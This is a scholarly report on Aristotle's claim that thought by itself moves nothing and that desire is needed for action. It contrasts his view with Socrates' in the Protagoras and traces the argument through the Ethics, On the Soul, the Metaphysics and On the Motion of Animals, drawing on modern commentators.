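# Aristotle on why knowledge alone does not move us to act

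## What did Aristotle claim, and whom was he answering?

Aristotle (384–322 BC) was a Greek philosopher who spent about twenty years in Plato's school in Athens and later founded his own there. He wrote a good deal about what makes animals move and people act, and he held that thinking by itself never gets anyone to do anything. Action also requires desire (*orexis*), his general word for striving towards something or away from it.

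The best-known statement of the view is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, his main work on how to live: "Intellect itself, however, moves nothing" (VI.2, 1139a35–36; the last number gives the page, column and line in Immanuel Bekker's edition of the Greek, which scholars use whatever the translation). The rest of the sentence, which is quoted less often but matters just as much, makes an exception for practical thought that aims at an end. Aristotle's view is that thought moves people when it works towards something they are after, not merely because it is true or because they have it in mind.

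The sentence leaves open whether reasoning can give a person a new end or can only serve an end they already have. It also leaves open whether practical thought provides motivation of its own or only directs the motivation that comes from desire. A few lines earlier, Aristotle traces action to decision (*prohairesis*, "choice" in W. D. Ross's translation), and decision to desire together with reasoning towards an end, so desire alone is not sufficient for action in the full sense.

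### The Socratic view

Aristotle names no opponent in VI.2, but the obvious one is Plato's teacher Socrates, whom he criticizes by name in Book VII. Socrates left no writings. The fullest version of his view is in Plato's *Protagoras*, a dialogue in which he questions Protagoras, a famous paid teacher of virtue. Socrates says there that most people think of knowledge as a kind of slave that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about (352b–c). He and Protagoras hold instead that whoever has learned what is good and what is bad will act on that knowledge, whatever they feel.

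But people report counterexamples all the time. A man knows that he shouldn't drink so much, drinks anyway, and explains that pleasure overcame him. Socrates replies that this explanation makes no sense once someone spells it out.

Socrates starts by asking why people call such pleasures bad (353c–354e). He argues that it is because they later bring disease and poverty, which are painful, and not because they are enjoyable. Likewise, people call military service and cautery good, though painful, because they later bring health, safety or wealth, which give pleasure or relieve pain. Socrates challenges anyone to name a different standard, and nobody can. But then "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, as are "bad" and "painful", so we can swap them (355b–e). "He did what was bad, knowing it to be bad, because pleasure overcame him" becomes "because the good overcame him", which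 sounds ridiculous. The only sense Socrates can find in it is that the man accepted more bad in exchange for less good.

Socrates says the man makes that trade because he misjudges the sizes of the pleasures and pains. Just as things look bigger when they are near and smaller when they are far off, pleasures and pains seem bigger or smaller depending on how near they are in time (356c–357b). An art of measurement would save people from this mistake by correcting for distance, and such an art is a kind of knowledge. So what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance (357e), and no one willingly goes after what they think bad (358c–d). This conclusion covers belief as well as knowledge, so someone who merely thinks another course better, and is free to take it, will take it.

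This leads quickly to the claim that virtue is knowledge. Socrates argues that cowards don't know what is and isn't dreadful, so courage is knowing it (360c–d), and by the end he is trying to show that justice and temperance are knowledge too (361b). Driver (2001) explains in *Uneasy Virtue* that if virtue and knowledge are the same thing, nobody can have the relevant knowledge without being virtuous, or be virtuous without that knowledge. She points out that Aristotle keeps a weaker tie between the two. He thinks that no one is fully good without practical wisdom (*phronesis*, the excellence of thought that deliberates truly about living well), and that no one has practical wisdom without good character, but he doesn't treat them as the same thing. His view is still fairly close to Socrates'.

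The Socratic argument depends on the premise that the good and the pleasant are the same, which Protagoras was reluctant to grant when Socrates first raised it (351c–d). It also depends on an assumption that is easier to miss, that once people see which option has the better balance of pleasure over pain, they choose it. Socrates simply asks whether it could be otherwise (356b–c). This assumption is reasonable if everyone always wants the good and wants nothing else. But it means that even in Socrates' own account, knowledge moves people only together with a constant desire that he assumes everyone shares. He could probably have accepted the sentence from VI.2 without giving up much.

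The deeper disagreement is about whether there is only one kind of desire, which always follows a person's judgment of what is good, as Socrates thought, or several kinds, which can conflict with that judgment. In *On the Soul* III.10 Aristotle describes much the same situation as Socrates, and agrees that distance matters, since a pleasant thing close at hand looks good without qualification to someone who fails to look ahead (433b5–10). But he explains the situation by two conflicting desires, one for the thing at hand and one that goes with reasoning about the future, while Socrates explained it by a single desire and a faulty measurement.

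### Where Aristotle sets out his account

Aristotle left no treatise on desire, and his remarks on it are scattered across several books with different purposes. Pearson, in *Aristotle on Desire*, therefore calls his reconstruction "in part a piece of detective work". He thinks the remarks add up to a fairly systematic view, with some tensions that Aristotle may never have resolved.

Two of the works are on ethics, the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Eudemian Ethics*. According to the introductory note to Anthony Kenny's translation of *The Eudemian Ethics* (2011), they are named after their first editors, Aristotle's son Nicomachus and his pupil Eudemus. The *Nicomachean Ethics* is much better known and contains most of what Aristotle says about deliberation, character and practical wisdom. The *Eudemian Ethics* covers similar topics, and its wording is sometimes sharper. The two works share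 three books, including the one that contains "Intellect itself, however, moves nothing", so the claim appears in both.

*On the Soul* approaches the matter from biology. In its third book, Aristotle asks which capacity makes an animal move from place to place, so his claim there covers animals in general, while the *Ethics* is about human action. In *On the Motion of Animals*, he then asks how the soul moves the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) describes this work as a dense treatise of only seven Bekker pages that builds directly on *On the Soul* and offers one explanation for the movement of everything from insects to human agents. Many scholars thought it a forgery until work in 1912 and 1913, and later Martha Nussbaum's 1978 edition, put its authenticity beyond doubt. In the *Metaphysics*, which is about being and its causes, Aristotle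 divides thought into kinds. The *Politics*, which is about cities and their constitutions, matters here for what he says about law and education.

### The parts of the soul

Aristotle uses "soul" (*psyche*) to mean whatever makes a living thing alive and able to do what it does, so plants have souls too. He outlines the parts of the human soul in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.13 because he thinks anyone who wants to make citizens good, as the lawgivers of Crete and Sparta did, must know about the soul, just as an eye doctor must know about eyes. He aims only for the precision this purpose needs, and leaves open whether the parts are really separable or differ only in definition, like the convex and concave sides of a curve (1102a28–32).

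Aristotle divides the soul into a part that has reason and a part that lacks it. Some of the part without reason handles nutrition and growth, which continue in our sleep and have nothing to do with reason. The rest is the part that desires. It doesn't reason, but it can listen to reason, as a person takes account of what a father or a friend tells them rather than as one follows a mathematical proof (1102b30–33). Aristotle infers this from the way people warn, scold and encourage one another, which would make little sense if desires never responded. He considers the desiring part distinct because it can also resist reason. He compares a person at odds with themselves to someone with a paralysed limb, who means to move it right and sees it go left.

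Here Aristotle disagrees with Socrates about virtue. If a part of us doesn't reason but can follow reason well or badly, then that part can be in a good or bad state, and its good state won't be knowledge. Aristotle therefore distinguishes two kinds of virtue. Practical wisdom is a virtue of thought, while generosity and temperance are virtues of character, which are settled states of feeling and desiring as one should.

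### Three kinds of desire

*On the Soul* II.3 divides desire into three kinds (414b2). Appetite (*epithumia*) is for what is pleasant. Aristotle's examples are hunger and thirst, as when a person comes in from the heat and wants a glass of water. Spirit (*thumos*) is the desire involved in anger and in concern for honour, as when someone mocked by a colleague in a meeting wants to hit back. Wish (*boulesis*) is for an end taken to be good, as when a patient wants to be healthy again. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that nobody wishes for anything without thinking it good (I.10, 1369a). But wishing doesn't commit a person to doing anything. People can wish to live for ever, or for a certain athlete to win, though they can do nothing to bring about either (*Nicomachean Ethics* III.2).

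English translations use "appetite" and "desire" each for two different Greek words. This report uses "desire" for the general term and "appetite" for the desire for pleasure, while J. A. Smith's translation of *On the Soul* does the reverse.

The threefold division comes largely from Plato, as Pearson notes, and specifically from Book IV of the *Republic*, which splits the soul into reasoning, spirited and appetitive parts. So when Aristotle disagrees with the Socrates of the *Protagoras*, he draws partly on another of Plato's dialogues. He also changes what he borrows, because he wants to treat desire as one capacity that takes three forms. In *On the Soul* III.9 he complains that Plato's kind of division breaks desire up, putting wish in the reasoning part and appetite and spirit in the part without reason (432b4–7).

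Aristotle doesn't resolve an apparent conflict about where desire belongs in the soul. *Nicomachean Ethics* I.13 puts "the whole desiring element" in the part that only listens to reason, but the remark in *On the Soul* seems to put wish, a kind of desire, in the part that has reason. If wish belongs to reason, then reason has a desire of its own, and "intellect itself moves nothing" is a much milder claim than it would be if every desire came from outside reason.

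### Theoretical, practical and productive thought

The claim in VI.2 also depends on what Aristotle means by "practical" thought. In *Metaphysics* VI.1 he says that all thought is practical, productive or theoretical. These kinds differ mainly in their purpose. He illustrates this in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.7 with a carpenter and a geometer, who may both be looking for the same right angle. The carpenter wants it as far as it helps with the work, while the geometer wants to know what it is (1098a29–32).

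The geometer's thinking is theoretical, and truth is the only standard it has to meet. Practical thought must be true and also agree with right desire (VI.2, 1139a29–31). An observation in VI.5 helps to show why. Too much pleasure or pain doesn't spoil anyone's judgement that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, but it does spoil judgements about what to do, because someone corrupted by pleasure no longer sees the end they should be acting for (1140b13–19).

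Productive thought is the kind a builder uses. Building is a skill, a capacity to make things with true reasoning, and its end is the house, which remains when the work is over. Aristotle distinguishes such production (*poiesis*) from action (*praxis*) in VI.4, and he explains in VI.5 that making has an end beyond itself, while the end of action is acting well. A generous person who helps a neighbour with the rent wants the neighbour to keep the flat. But generosity takes more than bringing that result about, since a person could do so by accident or to impress a third party. Driver quotes the three conditions Aristotle sets in Book II of the *Ethics*, of which knowledge is one: the person must know what they are doing, must choose it for its own sake, and must do it from a firm character (1105a28–34).

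Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from skill by comparing errors made on purpose with errors made unwillingly (1140b22–24). A builder who lays a crooked wall on purpose is a better builder than one who can't help it, but a person who treats a friend badly on purpose is not a better person than one who does so by mistake. If that's right, it counts against modelling virtue on a skill, as Socrates does with his art of measurement. Socrates would presumably answer that no one who had mastered that art could willingly misuse it, so the dispute again depends on whether all desire follows a person's judgment of what is good.

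Production also depends on practical thought for its purpose. Everyone who makes something makes it for some further purpose (1139b1–3), as when people build houses to live in them. Ends generally serve further ends in this way, and the highest end is happiness (*eudaimonia*). Wiitala, in *Note on the Translation*, often renders the Greek as "a happy life", because Aristotle means a life that goes well as a whole, not a feeling. In *Nicomachean Ethics* I.7, Aristotle calls happiness complete, sufficient on its own to make a life lacking in nothing, and the goal of all human action (1097b14–21). The practically wise person has this end in view when deliberating about what makes for a good life in general, whereas a doctor or a trainer thinks only about health or strength.

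## Why can thought by itself not move anyone to act?

A person can know everything a doctor knows and still treat nobody. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle gives this as one of several reasons to think that people need something besides knowledge before they act. He uses the doctor again in a tighter argument in the *Metaphysics*, and in the *Ethics* he argues from a comparison between thinking and wanting.

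### Thought that nobody acts on

In *On the Soul* III.9, Aristotle asks what in the soul makes an animal move from place to place, and he works by elimination. It can't be nutrition, because plants take in food and stay where they are. It can't be perception either, because many animals perceive but stay in one spot all their lives. He adds that these animals aren't defective, since they reproduce and grow to maturity. He then gives four reasons why it can't be the mind (432b26–433a6).

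Aristotle begins with theoretical thought. Unless forced, an animal moves only when it is pursuing or avoiding something. But theoretical thought is never about what can be done, and it includes no instruction to pursue or avoid anything. So it is not what sets animals moving.

How much this premise rules out depends on what makes a thought theoretical. Here as elsewhere, Aristotle distinguishes theoretical from practical thought by their ends (433a14–15), so even the knowledge that a certain mushroom is poisonous can be theoretical, for someone writing a field guide. If only thoughts about things nobody can change were theoretical, the premise would not cover such knowledge, which might move people. Aristotle's distinction makes the premise safer but also nearly true by definition. An opponent can accept it and still ask whether thought about what to do could move us on its own.

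Aristotle's other three reasons answer this opponent. One is that even when we think of something to pursue or avoid, an order to pursue or avoid it doesn't follow at once. People often think of something frightening without thought commanding fear, though the heart may react. This example is slightly awkward for him, since the thought does seem to have moved the heart. But *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion* (Coren 2019) quotes a passage from *On the Motion of Animals* in which Aristotle classes such movements of the heart as involuntary, because they happen when something appears to us and without any command from thought. So he can say that someone whose heart pounds while reading about sharks hasn't fled from anything. That seems right, but it means that "moves nothing" has to refer to action, not to every bodily effect of thinking.

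The next reason is that a person may conclude that they should do something and then follow an appetite instead, as in weakness of will. Socrates would deny that this ever happens to someone who knows better. But even if it does, it shows only that a command from thought isn't always enough to produce action, not that something besides thought moves people when they do obey. A wet match won't light when struck, but that doesn't mean dryness is what lights a dry one. Similarly, the thought "I should get up" might get people out of bed by itself, so long as no contrary appetite interferes. To rule this out, Aristotle needs a reason to think that desire also moves the people who do get up, and III.9 doesn't give one.

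Aristotle's last example is the doctor. Someone who has medical knowledge isn't necessarily healing anyone, so something other than the knowledge must control whether they act on it (433a4–6). As it stands, this argument is easy to resist, because the doctor may be asleep or have no patient, and then they lack an opportunity, not a desire. A better test is whether a doctor who is awake, next to a patient, and has the right medicine to hand will necessarily treat the patient. Aristotle considers this kind of case in the *Metaphysics*.

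At the end of III.9, Aristotle argues that desire can't fully account for movement either, because self-controlled people want the thing they are resisting and yet act on thought instead (433a6–8). The chapter therefore closes without identifying a mover. But this example has the same weakness as the one about people who ignore their own better judgement. It shows that a particular appetite can be overcome, but not what overcomes it. Someone on a diet who refuses a slice of cake may be acting on a wish to be healthy, which is also a desire.

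### Why a doctor's knowledge can also make people ill

Book IX of Aristotle's *Metaphysics* is about powers, meaning capacities to cause or undergo change. A power that does not involve reason has only one effect, so a hot thing can only heat. Powers that depend on reason, among which Aristotle includes every productive skill in IX.2, can have contrary effects. Medicine, for example, can produce disease as well as health (1046b4–7).

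Aristotle explains that knowing medicine means having an account of what health is, and that this account also reveals what disease is, because disease is the lack of health. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026), an article on these chapters, illustrates this with an example from an ancient commentary. If health is the right proportion of hot and wet elements in a living body, then disease is the lack of that proportion, and whoever understands one understands the other. To take a modern case, a doctor who knows what dose of a drug will steady a patient's heart probably also knows what dose will stop it.

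In IX.5 Aristotle argues from this to the need for desire (1048a5–11):

1. When a power without reason meets something it can act on, in the right conditions, it has to act. A hot stone in cold water heats the water.
2. A rational power, such as medicine, can produce either of two contrary effects.
3. If a rational power also had to act whenever the conditions were right, it would produce both effects at once, and the doctor would make the same patient healthy and ill.
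4. That is impossible.
5. So something other than the power settles which effect comes about.

In W. D. Ross's translation, Aristotle concludes that there must be "something else that decides; I mean by this, desire or will". "Will" is a bit misleading, because the Greek word is *prohairesis*, which Aristotle uses for decision in the *Ethics*. The 1984 edition of Ross's translation has "choice" instead.

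This argument is much better than the one in *On the Soul*, because it answers the objection that knowledge might fail to move us only when something blocks it, as damp stops a match from lighting. Here the patient is present, the conditions are right and nothing interferes, yet the doctor's knowledge still leaves two outcomes open. Removing more obstacles wouldn't make either of them happen. But once the doctor desires one of them, Aristotle thinks the action has to follow (1048a13–15). He says there is no need to add "if nothing external prevents it", because a person has the power only under certain conditions, which already include the absence of external obstacles.

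One possible objection to the second premise is that Aristotle doesn't treat the two effects as equals. He says that medicine is concerned with health in its own right and with disease only accidentally, so perhaps medical knowledge leads to healing by default, and only a doctor who wanted to poison people would need a desire as well. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* suggests that health comes first in the order of definition, but that this doesn't move anyone to produce it. Health is a single condition, while the countless ways of being ill have in common only that they fall short of health, so we have to define disease in terms of health.

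The argument has a larger gap between "something else decides" and "desire decides", because it has yet to rule out more knowledge as the something else. Suppose the doctor also knows that health is good for the patient. By Aristotle's own principle, whoever knows what is good for the patient also knows what is bad for them, so a poisoner could use this extra knowledge just as well, and something must still settle which way the doctor goes. Socrates' answer, that no one who knew the good would choose the bad, already assumes a desire for the good. Chance could settle the matter, but then the patient would get well only by luck, even with an expert in the room.

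The negative half of the argument is convincing. The positive half is less clear, mostly because of the word "decisively". Aristotle says that a person will do whichever of two things they desire decisively, but in this passage he gives no way to tell which desire is decisive except by seeing which one the person acts on. If that is all "decisive" means, the claim can't be false and doesn't explain much.

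Scholars also disagree about what knowledge contributes. Stephen Makin, Jonathan Beere and others take medicine to be a single power to either heal or harm. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* argues instead that medical knowledge by itself only enables a doctor to think about what health and disease are. To bring either about, the doctor also needs a desire and has to work out how to get the desired result in this patient. The article points out that IX.2 mentions the expert's account and the soul's origin of motion separately (1046b16–21). It also cites Ross's 1924 commentary, which explains the difference in result by the desire that goes with the account, to cure in one case and to kill in the other. On both views knowledge leaves the outcome open, but the article's view fits better with *On the Soul*, where Aristotle denies that knowledge starts the movement.

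The argument is about people with expertise and probably not about animals in general. The philosopher Helen Steward cites the same lines as evidence that Aristotle thought many animals have a power to act or refrain from acting, partly because he seems to say that "the animal" does whatever it decisively desires. But according to the article, the Greek sentence has no stated subject. Ross supplied "the animal", and the next sentence is about those who have a rational power.

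Aristotle's examples are skills, so the argument applies directly to production. An engineer needs much the same knowledge of what keeps a tower standing to build one as to demolish it, and that knowledge doesn't determine whether there will be a tower. The argument also extends to action, at least where action relies on knowledge that people can use for opposite ends. For example, someone who knows what would comfort a grieving friend usually also knows what would hurt them.

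### Asserting and pursuing

The argument in the *Ethics* comes from the second chapter of Book VI, on *The Intellectual Virtues*. Aristotle lists three things in the soul that might control action and truth: perception, intellect and desire. He rules out perception as a source of action because the lower animals perceive but have no share in action (1139a17–20). This seems to conflict with *On the Soul*, where animals move themselves. Bermúdez, in *Can reason establish the goals of action?*, explains that Aristotle has a broad sense of agency, which includes animals, and a narrow one for human adults, who can reason about what they do. Aristotle uses the narrow sense in VI.2.

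He then compares the two remaining candidates, saying that pursuit and avoidance are to desire what assertion and denial are to thought (1139a21–22). *On the Soul* supplies a further premise, that whoever moves is pursuing or avoiding something. Since thought by itself only asserts and denies, and pursuing and avoiding belong to desire, a person who thinks but desires nothing will never pursue or avoid anything, and so won't act. Aristotle doesn't set the argument out in this form, but he accepts each step.

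Aristotle does set out an account of decision, which he defines here as desire that involves deliberation. For a decision to be good, the reasoning must be true, the desire must be right, and the person must desire what the reasoning favours (1139a22–26). Someone who correctly judges that they owe a friend an apology, but only wants to avoid the friend, does not make a good decision. Neither does someone who has a decent desire to apologize but has misremembered which friend they insulted.

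Since a decision comes from desire together with reasoning towards an end, Aristotle concludes that nobody can make one without both thought and a state of character (1139a31–35). Character matters because it affects which ends a person cares about. In support, he says that people can't act well or badly without both thought and character. L. H. G. Greenwood, who edited Book VI in 1909, rejected this remark because it seems to support the conclusion with a claim that depends on that conclusion. Baker (2024), in *Nicomachean Revision in the ‘Common Books’*, defends it by arguing that Aristotle sometimes reasons from what is clearer to us, even when it isn't more basic. It is arguably more obvious that acting well takes good thinking and good character than that every decision takes thought and character.

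Aristotle then says that thought by itself moves nothing, except for thought that is practical and aims at an end. He adds that decisions can't be about the past. Nobody decides to have sacked Troy, because people deliberate about what is still to come and could turn out either way, and the past can't be undone (1139b5–11). So a historian who knows exactly how Troy fell might use that knowledge to plan a better wall, but can't make a decision about the fall itself.

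The sentence is in one of the books that the two *Ethics* share, but Baker argues that it wasn't in the original Eudemian version. He follows two French commentators, René Antoine Gauthier and Jean Yves Jolif, who proposed that 1139a31–b11 is a note that Aristotle added later and his first editor put in the wrong place. Without these lines, the chapter goes directly from what counts as success for each kind of thought to the virtues of each. The words for truth, virtue and function appear repeatedly in the rest of the chapter but never in the eighteen lines of the proposed note. The note also uses the *Nicomachean* spelling of the word for acting well, *eupraxia*, where the undisputed Eudemian books have *eupragia*.

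Baker's more philosophical evidence is that the proposed note defines practical thought by its connection with desire, as *On the Soul* III.9–10 does. The previous chapter of the *Ethics* divides thought by its objects, into thought about things whose principles can't be otherwise and thought about things that can. Baker takes this division to be Aristotle's earlier view. If he is right, Aristotle added the claim that thought itself moves nothing after changing his mind about what makes thought practical. The vocabulary evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only eighteen lines, which is little text for dating a doctrine.

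### Practical truth

For Aristotle, practical thought aims at truth in agreement with right desire. Scholars call this "practical truth", though Pakaluk points out in *The Great Question of Practical Truth, and a Diminutive Answer* that Aristotle uses the phrase only once. The idea is puzzling because we normally think that whether a statement is true doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people bring about practical truths by acting. To explain her view, Pakaluk imagines a hiker who drops a rock off a cliff to show a companion how exposed they are. The description "showing him how exposed this cliff is" first states the hiker's plan, and the hiker makes it true by carrying out that plan. If Aristotle meant this, nobody can reach practical truth just by thinking, because no such truth exists until someone acts.

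Pakaluk argues that Aristotle had something simpler in mind. In VI.2, the reasoning in a decision has to be true, and elsewhere in Book VI people reach truth by affirming or denying something. So for Pakaluk, practical truths are true statements about what is good or what is to be done, such as "money is to be procured" when someone needs to buy a friend a birthday present. They are true, he says, because they correspond to correct desire. Broadie (2016), in *Practical Truth in Aristotle*, sees merits in Anscombe's interpretation but questions whether it is a plausible account of what Aristotle meant.

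Pakaluk's view has a strange consequence, which he illustrates with a pig that can reason. A healthy pig naturally wants to lie in the mud. If it says "It's good to lie in the mud" and wants to, its statement is true. If it is sick and says the same thing without wanting to, Pakaluk counts the statement as not true, because the pig is only repeating a practical truth as a piece of theory. His test is whether the pig lies down when it sees mud. This is hard to accept, because a patient who has lost all appetite seems to be right in saying "I ought to eat something". Aristotle's wording also mentions truth and agreement with desire separately, which suggests that truth is possible without that agreement.

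Christiana Olfert defends a view close to Pakaluk's in a book reviewed in *Aristotle on Practical Truth* (Aufderheide, 2018). She holds that practical truth is the truth about what is good without qualification for a particular person, given all of that person's circumstances, and that this same good makes the person's thought true and their desire right. She also holds that people who find something good and achievable are thereby moved to pursue it. The argument from asserting and pursuing relied on a gap between the two. If Olfert is right, there is no such gap when people make assertions about what is good and achievable for them.

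Aufderheide raises an alternative, which he credits to Broadie. Aristotle sometimes uses "truth" as a term of praise for an intellectual achievement. On this reading, practical thought deserves the term only when the thinker is right and has a desire that agrees. The patient's thought about eating is then perfectly true but hasn't yet succeeded as practical thought. This fits III.9 better, since the person there who acts against their own judgement seems to have the right thought but lack a strong enough desire to follow it. Olfert would need to explain that person differently, and Aufderheide mentions this among the projects her book leaves for further work.

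### Are there two movers or one?

Aristotle seems to contradict himself about what causes movement. In III.9 he denies that either mind or desire accounts for it. At the start of III.10 he says that both can produce it (433a9–13), but a few lines later he says that the faculty of desire is the only mover (433a21).

The mind that Aristotle readmits as a cause of movement in III.10 is practical thought, which reasons for the sake of something. Such reasoning starts from an object of desire, and the last step in the thinking is the first step of the action (433a15–17). Suppose a woman wants to talk to her sister, works out that she needs her phone, remembers that it is in the kitchen, and gets up. Her thinking helped to move her, since without it she would have had no reason to go to the kitchen in particular, but it started from something she wanted. So Aristotle can consistently say that practical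 thought moves people and that thought by itself doesn't.

Aristotle goes on to say that there is only one mover. He reasons that if mind and desire were two sources of movement, they would have to produce it through something they had in common, so he looks for what is present in every case (433a21–26). Mind never produces movement without desire, because people who act on their calculations are also acting on a wish, and wish is a kind of desire. But desire can produce movement against calculation, as appetite does when someone gives in to it. So only desire is present every time. III.9 lacked this step, which is needed because it covers people who obey their better judgement as well as those who don't.

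The step depends on the claim that there is a wish behind every calculated action. A critic could object that this is true only by definition, because if Aristotle calls anything that leads from calculation to action a "wish", and calls every wish a desire, he will never find mind moving anyone to act without desire. His remark that people can wish to live for ever gives "wish" some independent meaning, but it shows only that people can wish without acting. It doesn't show that they always wish when they act on calculation, which he seems to assume. And if wish itself belongs to reason, even the full argument would not show that every desire comes from outside reason, as Hume is often taken to have thought.

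Coren reads the two chapters as one continuous argument. On this reading, Aristotle argues in III.9 that no single capacity is enough to explain how animals move themselves around, though one is enough to explain some other things, such as growth. In III.10 he adds that several capacities work together, with desire as the primary one. This is probably the best way to remove the contradiction, since it doesn't require Aristotle to have changed his mind. It also makes sense of self-controlled people, who feel an appetite but act on thought and wish together.

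In another sense Aristotle does allow many movers. They are one in kind, because they all belong to the faculty of desire, but several in number, because a person's desires can conflict (433b5–13). He also says that the object of desire comes before the desire, since it moves the animal without moving. Bermúdez denies that this puts the source of action outside the agent, because an object moves an animal only as something pleasant or painful, and that depends on the animal's state. He cites Aristotle's remark that the smell of food is pleasant to those who are hungry and not to those who have eaten their fill. Someone who passes a bakery after a large lunch can recognize the smell of fresh bread as easily as before without being moved to stop.

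## How do desire and thought together produce a movement?

If the smell of bread stops only a hungry walker, Aristotle has to explain what the bread and the hunger each contribute, and how together they make the walker change direction. He outlines his answer in *On the Soul* III.10 and gives the bodily details in *On the Motion of Animals*.

Two of Aristotle's other views make this harder for him to explain than it was for earlier Greek thinkers. They assumed that only a moving thing can move anything else, so they thought the soul was itself in motion and passed that motion on to the body. Aristotle denies that the soul can be in motion, since he takes it to be what makes a body alive, not a further thing with a size of its own. He also argues in the *Physics* that nothing moves itself in the strict sense, because the mover and what it moves must differ. So he needs something in the animal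 that can start a movement without being moved itself.

### The mover, the moved mover and the animal

In III.10 Aristotle distinguishes three factors in any movement: what starts it, what it works through, and what ends up moving (433b13–18). In the case of an animal they are:

1. a good that the animal can achieve by acting, which moves the animal without itself moving;
2. desire, which moves the animal because the good has first moved desire;
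3. the animal, which moves.

Suppose a thirsty hiker sees a spring below the path. The spring doesn't change when she notices it, but she starts to want the water, and wanting it gets her to climb down. Desire needs perception or thought to give it an object, but neither of these can move her legs without desire.

Aristotle says that the object moves the animal "by being apprehended in thought or imagination" (433b12). Klaus Corcilius, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on *On the Motion of Animals*, infers that the first mover is strictly the animal's awareness of the object, not the object itself. This seems right, since the hiker would climb down even if the spring were an illusion. If so, "the good" in the three-part scheme is short for "the good as the animal grasps it".

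In chapter 6 of *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle reduces everything that moves an animal to thought and desire (700b17–24). Wish, spirit and appetite are all forms of desire, while decision involves both thought and desire. He groups perception and appearance (*phantasia*, the capacity for things to appear to an animal when they are not present) with thought, because all three are ways of telling things apart. "Thought" here is therefore broad enough to include a dog's seeing a bone, though Aristotle denies that dogs reason.

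### Why the object must look good and within reach

Most things that an animal perceives or a person thinks about don't move them to act. Aristotle says that only an end of action does, meaning something for the sake of which the animal can do something else. Such an end has to seem good, but it needn't be good. A castaway who drinks seawater, for example, pursues something that seems good to him but will harm him. The pleasant can also move an animal, because it is an apparent good (700b28–29).

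Scholars disagree about whether a rabbit has to see a carrot *as* good to go after it. Nussbaum and several others think it does. Corcilius and Gregoric (2013), in *Aristotle's Model of Animal Motion*, argue that pleasure and pain are enough. On their reading, animals naturally feel pleasure at whatever helps to keep their bodies in their natural state and pain at whatever disturbs it. A hungry rabbit therefore enjoys carrots and goes for them, and it stops when it has eaten so many that it no longer enjoys them. This account assumes less about the rabbit's mind, and it suits a theory that is meant to cover insects too. People need a richer account, since they wish only for what they think good.

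The good must also be one that action can bring about, so it must be something that could turn out either way (433a29–30). Someone who wishes to live for ever has an object of desire but can take no step towards it. According to the Encyclopedia entry, the animal only has to take the object to be within its reach. This reading is sensible, because a dog will chase a squirrel it has no chance of catching.

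### How an absent thing can move an animal

The hiker might also walk towards a spring she can't see, because she remembers it from last year. It is odd to say that the spring moves her, since it is a mile away and may have dried up. Aristotle uses the idea of appearance to explain how it can.

Aristotle thinks that perceiving something changes the sense organs, and that the change can outlast the perception, much as one heated part of a thing heats the part next to it. He explains after-images, dreams and memories this way. What remains has some of the power of the original object, which is why we "shudder and are frightened at a mere idea" (701b22). Corcilius and Gregoric give the example of a hungry dog that goes round the corner to a butcher's shop because someone once fed it there. The meat it remembers affects its body as meat in front of it would. The dog carries a trace of earlier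 meals that acts on it now, so the distant shop and the future meal don't have to act on it directly.

Aristotle holds that animals need appearance to desire anything (433b28–29). In many animals, appearance only preserves or repeats what they have perceived. People can also use it in calculating, because they can combine several appearances into one (434a5–10) to picture a result they have never seen. Corcilius and Gregoric add that thoughts about general or merely possible things affect the body in the same way, since Aristotle holds that all human thinking relies on appearances.

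This last step is less convincing than the story about the dog. An appearance gets its power from the perceptions it came from. That explanation works well when someone pictures a meal, but a person who thinks about a pension in thirty years may have in mind only some words or a picture of a letter from the bank. Corcilius and Gregoric accept that people can give appearances meanings that have little to do with where the appearances came from. It is then unclear why such an appearance should affect the body according to its meaning rather than its origin, and Aristotle doesn't seem to address this.

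### From the heart to the limbs

Aristotle treats the heart as the centre of both perception and movement. Aristotle, in *On the Motion of Animals* 8, says that thinking of something to pursue or avoid necessarily changes the temperature of the body, though we don't notice it when the change is small. Corcilius and Gregoric reconstruct the whole process roughly as follows:

1. The object changes a sense organ, and the change travels through the blood vessels to the heart, where the animal perceives the object.
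2. If the object is pleasant or painful, the area around the heart heats up or cools down.
3. The heat or cold makes the inborn breath (*pneuma*), a kind of air in the region of the heart, expand or contract.
4. The breath pushes and pulls on the sinews, and the sinews move the bones.
5. Meanwhile, the heat or cold also hardens or softens the flesh around the joints, so that each limb has something firm to push against.

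The breath is needed to turn warmth into mechanical force, since warmth by itself doesn't push anything. Some interpreters have taken the breath to be the place where mind acts on body, like the pineal gland in Descartes. Corcilius rejects this in his Encyclopedia entry, pointing out that Aristotle connects the breath with heating and cooling, not directly with the soul.

Aristotle compares animal movement to automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases the cables and sets the whole figure going (701b2–10). He also compares it to a toy cart that a child pushes straight ahead but that runs in a circle because its wheels are unequal in size. In both cases, a small or simple push produces a movement whose form depends on how the thing is built. He adds that a tiny shift of the rudder moves the prow a long way, and that a slight change near the heart can likewise make a person blush or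 turn pale. But puppets and carts only pass motion along, while parts of an animal also grow and shrink as they warm and cool. An animal's movement also starts from its awareness of something, and a puppet is not aware of anything.

To move, limbs also need something that stays still. A forearm swings from the elbow, and a walking animal pushes against the ground, which is why mice stuck in pitch can't move forward. Gregoric's *De Motu Animalium, Chapters 9 and 10* describes the treatise as partly a test of the principle that self-motion starts from something unmoved. Aristotle concludes that the body as a whole must have a resting point inside it. Since both arms can move at once, he argues that this point has no size and is the soul, in the heart. This is hard to accept as mechanics, because a point without size can't bear any load. Corcilius and Gregoric try to make sense of it by taking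 the resting point to be the animal's awareness of what it is after, on which the rest of the movement depends.

It is also unclear where desire belongs in this process. Corcilius identifies the bodily side of desire with the heating and cooling in step 2, and insists that desire also involves awareness of the object. But on his reading, the involuntary pounding of a frightened heart involves awareness and changes of temperature without desire, so desire must involve something more. Corcilius and Gregoric reply that in such cases the body reacts passively, without the proper link to what the animal perceives. This may be right, but they don't explain in much detail the link that distinguishes wanting something from merely reacting to it.

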